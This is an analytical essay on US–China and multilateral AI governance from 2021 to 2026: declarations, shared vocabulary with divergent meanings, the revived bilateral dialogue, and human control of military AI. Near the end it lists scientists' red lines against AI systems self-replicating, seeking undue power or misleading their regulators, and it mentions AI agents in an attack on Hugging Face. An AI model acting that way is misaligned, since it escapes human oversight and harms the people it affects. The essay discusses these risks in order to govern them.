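China published its own *Global AI Governance Action Plan* in July 2025 and proposed a new organisation for cooperation on AI, probably to be based in Shanghai. The table shows which subjects each text covers. A dash means the text omits the subject or mentions it only in passing. "Equality between states" includes promises to narrow gaps in access to AI.

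| Text | Who agreed | Catastrophic risk | Human control | Human rights | Democracy | Equality between states | Development |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNESCO Recommendation, 2021 | 193 states, with China, without the US | – | Yes | Yes | – | Yes | Yes |
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | 28 countries and the EU, with both | Yes | Yes | Yes | – | Yes | Yes |
| US-led UN resolution, 2024 | General Assembly, without a vote | – | – | Yes | – | Yes | Yes |
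| China-led UN resolution, 2024 | General Assembly, without a vote | – | – | Yes | – | Yes | Yes |
| US–China statement in Lima, 2024 | US and China | – | Nuclear weapons only | – | – | – | – |
| Paris statement, 2025 | About 60 countries, with China, without the US and Britain | – | – | Yes | – | Yes | Yes |
| Chinese action plan, 2025 | China alone | – | Yes | – | – | Yes | Yes |

Development and equality between states appear in every text except the short statement from Lima. Poorer countries have most of the votes at the UN, and helping them gain access to AI is uncontroversial. Hardly any of these passages commit a sum of money, so they are better evidence that governments endorse these goals than that they prioritize them.

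### How democracy drops out

Democracy is missing from the AI texts in the table, although governments agreed in 1948 that everyone has a right to take part in "periodic and genuine elections". Governments still use the word elsewhere. In September 2024, the Council of Europe, an organisation of 46 European states that protects human rights, opened a binding treaty on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law for signature. The United States, Britain and the European Union signed it on the first day. China's *Global AI Governance Initiative* of October 2023 also lists democracy and freedom among the common values of humanity. Western governments and China therefore both use the word when the other side isn't involved in the drafting. They presumably leave it out of joint texts because each side knows what the other means by it, and China's idea of democracy doesn't let voters remove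 the Communist Party.

The word returned in 2026 with a different meaning. At a summit in New Delhi in February, 88 countries and international organisations adopted a non-binding declaration on inclusive, "human-centric" AI, according to Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026). *AI Impact Summit 2026* (Bhavsar, 2026) lists the United States, China, Britain and the European Union among them, and puts "democratizing AI resources" first among the declaration's seven pillars. Democratising resources means giving more people access to computers, data and models, which a government can do without holding elections.

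The Trump administration had refused to sign in Paris but accepted the New Delhi text a year later, when the terms were easier for it. CADE's *AI Impact Summit in New Delhi adopts declaration* reports that participants endorsed only voluntary principles. Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact*, which gives a later count of 91 endorsements, says the text emphasises respect for national sovereignty. The opening lines, reprinted in NewsX's *What Is Delhi AI Declaration*, state that AI will fulfil its promise only when humanity shares the benefits. The signatories didn't specify how large anyone's share should be, so a government could accept this whether it preferred equal incomes or only a minimum for everyone.

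The United States would agree only to voluntary principles. In August 2025, the UN General Assembly decided to create a panel of 40 scientists and a yearly *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, with the first full session planned for Geneva in July 2026. A month later, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Security Council that the United States rejected any attempt by international bodies to control AI centrally. In February 2026, the Assembly approved the panel's members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. China's government supports making rules through the UN. It seems keener on international rules than the Chinese public, which preferred national ones in Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment.

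China gives up less than it seems to by supporting UN rules on AI. The UN decides by majority vote, most of its members are developing countries that want access to AI, and China offers to help them get it. The United States has the leading companies, so it has more to lose from rules that others write. Neither position shows how much the government cares about safety, and the two governments might well swap positions if China had the leading companies.

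### Familiar words, different meanings

Other words remain in the joint texts because both governments can use them without conceding anything. The most common is "human-centric". An American official is likely to take it as referring to individuals, with privacy and a right to complain. The usual Chinese counterpart is "people-centred", which the Communist Party also uses to describe its own rule, and there "the people" means a collective that the Party represents. A system that reports a dissident to the police can fit the Party's meaning but not the American one.

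Governments also rank human rights differently. The Chinese government puts the rights to subsistence and development first and says the others depend on them. American governments have mostly treated economic rights as policy goals rather than claims a person can take to court. A promise that AI will "respect human rights" therefore commits China mainly to raising living standards and the United States mainly to not interfering with people. Both would agree that an AI system must not kill or enslave anybody.

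"Controllable" is less familiar to Western readers. In Chinese technology policy, the word often appears in the phrase "independent and controllable", meaning that China can make its own chips and software without relying on foreign suppliers who might cut it off. An official who calls for "safe and controllable" AI may want systems that their operators can control, a supply chain that America can't block, or both.

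Some phrases have a purpose that an outsider would miss. China's 2024 resolution called for a "non-discriminatory business environment". This ordinary-sounding trade language was a response to the United States, which had been restricting sales of advanced chips to China since 2022. The United States could support the resolution because it describes the restrictions as a matter of national security, to which it thinks such language doesn't apply.

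The shared words can still be useful. To test whether two governments mean the same thing by a word, negotiators can ask both about a particular case. If American and Chinese officials had to say whether "human control" allows a system that can ignore its operator for ten minutes, they might find that they agree.

### The American and Chinese governments

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. The Americans called them "candid and constructive" and the Chinese "in-depth, professional, and constructive", according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. In Lima that November, Presidents Xi Jinping and Joe Biden affirmed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Britain, France and the United States had already made the same commitment in 2022, so only China's agreement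 was new.

Biden left office two months later, and the Geneva talks ended with his administration. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that they ended partly because diplomats and White House staff had run them, and no agency that tests AI models had a stake in continuing them. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, finds it remarkable that the two leading AI powers then went more than two years without official talks while the technology advanced quickly.

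The dialogue resumed on paper in May 2026, after Trump visited Beijing. China's foreign ministry announced that the two presidents had agreed to hold government talks on AI, as Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reports. Washington published no matching statement at the time, which Asia Society took as a sign that the Americans were less prepared. The two sides' teams discussed AI again during trade talks in September, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). When Xi visited Washington a few days later, both governments finally put something in writing. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints the two versions:

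| | White House | Chinese State Council |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | US–China Super Intelligence Dialogue | China–US AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Incidents | A bilateral communication channel | The same |

The versions are almost identical except for what they call the technology. They commit the governments to talk and to warn each other about accidents, but they don't limit what anyone may build. The White House said the leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The Chinese foreign ministry answered that it "respects the US side's wording", as Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports, and the State Council kept writing "AI".

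The presidents also described their aims differently. Before the summit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is", and added that China felt the same. At the White House, Xi said that both countries had the ability and the duty to keep AI under human control (Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026)). These positions are compatible, since someone could think AI is already under control and needs no new rules. But if Xi wanted new restrictions, he and Trump left Washington with different ideas of what the dialogue was for.

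A communication channel is a modest achievement, but it is useful if people answer. The American and Chinese armed forces already had telephone links in February 2023, when the United States shot down a Chinese balloon that had drifted across the country. The American defence secretary asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart, who declined the call. The first report of an AI incident through the new channel will be much better evidence of cooperation than the promise to set it up, because a government that reports an accident admits a failure to its rival.

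### From nuclear weapons to "major military actions"

Bessent told an audience in New York in early November that the new dialogue should help keep "human judgment firmly in command" of AI, The Straits Times reported. The agreement he described after the Shenzhen meeting would extend that principle from nuclear weapons to all major military actions. If both governments accept this, it is the most important agreement on AI they have reached, but there is little evidence that both do.

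No written statement after the talks included the agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), says the two sides agreed on a plan for improving relations, but it attributes the sentence about human control of AI to Xi alone. Nine months earlier, 35 of the 85 countries at a summit in Spain on military AI had signed a declaration that included human responsibility for AI-powered weapons. The United States and China attended but did not sign.

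Trump gave several accounts. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports his warning in Shenzhen that regulation could hold back innovation. The next day he told journalists that he and Xi would create some common safety mechanisms (TVN24's *Trump i Xi porozumieli się w sprawie AI*). He may distinguish between mechanisms that two leaders agree on privately and rules that an international body imposes, a distinction that many people who dislike the UN would not find odd.

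Bessent said the military understanding had "nothing to do with competition", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). In the same interview, he argued that American laboratories had to stay ahead to defend against dangerous Chinese models. Three days before the presidents met, the Commerce Department had tightened the limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. The two governments can treat weapons separately from trade, as the Americans and Soviets did, but an army that expects its rival to pull ahead has a reason to let machines decide faster.

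TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how the understanding would work or how anyone would check it. They would have to settle which actions are "major" and how much a human must do. If an officer has 40 seconds to approve a strike and sees one recommended target on a screen, a human is involved but has no way of judging whether the machine is right. Kitsch Liao, a China specialist at the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that commanders under wartime pressure could come to depend on such recommendations unless governments define which decisions humans must make.

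The nuclear statement leaves room for the same problem. Humans can keep the decision to launch while AI analyses the radar signals they use to judge whether an attack is under way. A Chinese article published by CISS, a security research centre at Tsinghua University, calls a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic and suggests that both sides consider the benefits of using AI there. It also calls for the governments to identify red lines that both could accept. Governments could therefore ban machines from launching weapons and still use AI extensively in the minutes before a launch.

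Even sincere leaders need officials who can carry out what they agree to. Asia Society describes a gap in both the United States and China between the people who understand AI models and the people with the power to act. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation has the most experience testing advanced models, but it can't stop a company from releasing one. A presidential order of June 2026 set up classified tests of what new models can do in cyberattacks, but participation is voluntary for companies. China has no single body with clear authority to judge the risks of frontier models. If the United States reported an incident, it isn't clear who in Beijing would have both the skill to understand the report and the rank to respond.

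Asia Society thinks chemical, biological and nuclear dangers may be the easiest place for the United States and China to start technical cooperation, because neither wants others to learn how to make such weapons. American nuclear scientists have tested Anthropic's models for such dangers in top-secret facilities since April 2024. China's own AI safety framework lists the misuse of AI for nuclear, biological and chemical weapons among its risks. These separate efforts are better evidence of a shared worry than a joint declaration would be, because neither government had to please the other when it began its own. Cyberattacks are a worse starting point, because each government accuses the other of carrying them out.

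### What scientists have signed

Scientists from China and the West have agreed on much more. The *International Dialogues on AI Safety* are a series of meetings that began in England in October 2023. Participants have included Yoshua Bengio of Canada and Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University, both winners of the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science. At their second meeting, in Beijing in March 2024, they warned of catastrophic or even existential risks to humanity within their lifetimes and proposed five red lines. No AI system should:

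- copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help
- take actions that unduly increase its own power and influence
- substantially help anyone design weapons of mass destruction
- carry out cyberattacks on its own that cause serious financial losses or similar harm
- consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it could cross the other lines.

Governments have not signed anything as precise or as easy to check as this list. People will still disagree about when an increase in power is "undue", and the list can be hard to apply. In the attack on Hugging Face, for example, whether the AI agents crossed the fourth line depends on how serious the harm was.

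In Venice in September 2024, the scientists called on states to prepare for AI emergencies together and develop ways to check one another's claims. In Shanghai in July 2025, they focused on keeping advanced systems under human control. Like the governments, they have said little about elections. They could agree without addressing elections because all five red lines concern what machines do, not who governs people.

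These statements don't show that most scientists in either country agree, because the organisers invite people who already take extreme risks seriously, and someone who thinks the danger is exaggerated has little reason to come. The Chinese signatures are probably also some evidence of officials' views, since a prominent professor in Beijing would be unlikely to sign a public statement that the leadership strongly opposed. Officials presumably at least tolerate the idea of red lines, but that is weak evidence that they would adopt them, because tolerating the idea commits them to nothing.

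Some Chinese officials have used similar language. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) collects their statements, including one that humanity must be able to "press the stop button at critical moments" and Premier Li Qiang's 2025 call for a widely supported global framework for AI as soon as possible. MIRI, an American research institute that wants a worldwide halt to superintelligence development, was looking for encouraging remarks, and a collection of Chinese speeches about winning the technological competition could be at least as long.

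Chinese experts who advise on the dialogue are less ambitious than the scientists in Beijing were. *China, US launch AI dialogue*, by aisafetychina, summarises their proposals from May 2026. One expert calls a sweeping framework for cooperation unrealistic and recommends narrow projects, such as exchanging methods of testing models and rehearsing an AI incident together. She also worries that one country could mistake the other's malfunctioning AI for a deliberate attack. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua suggests extending the Lima statement to other nuclear powers. Britain and France would find that easy because they had already made the commitment. The responses of Russia, India and Pakistan would better show whether states share the value of human control over nuclear weapons or whether only some have found it convenient to declare it.
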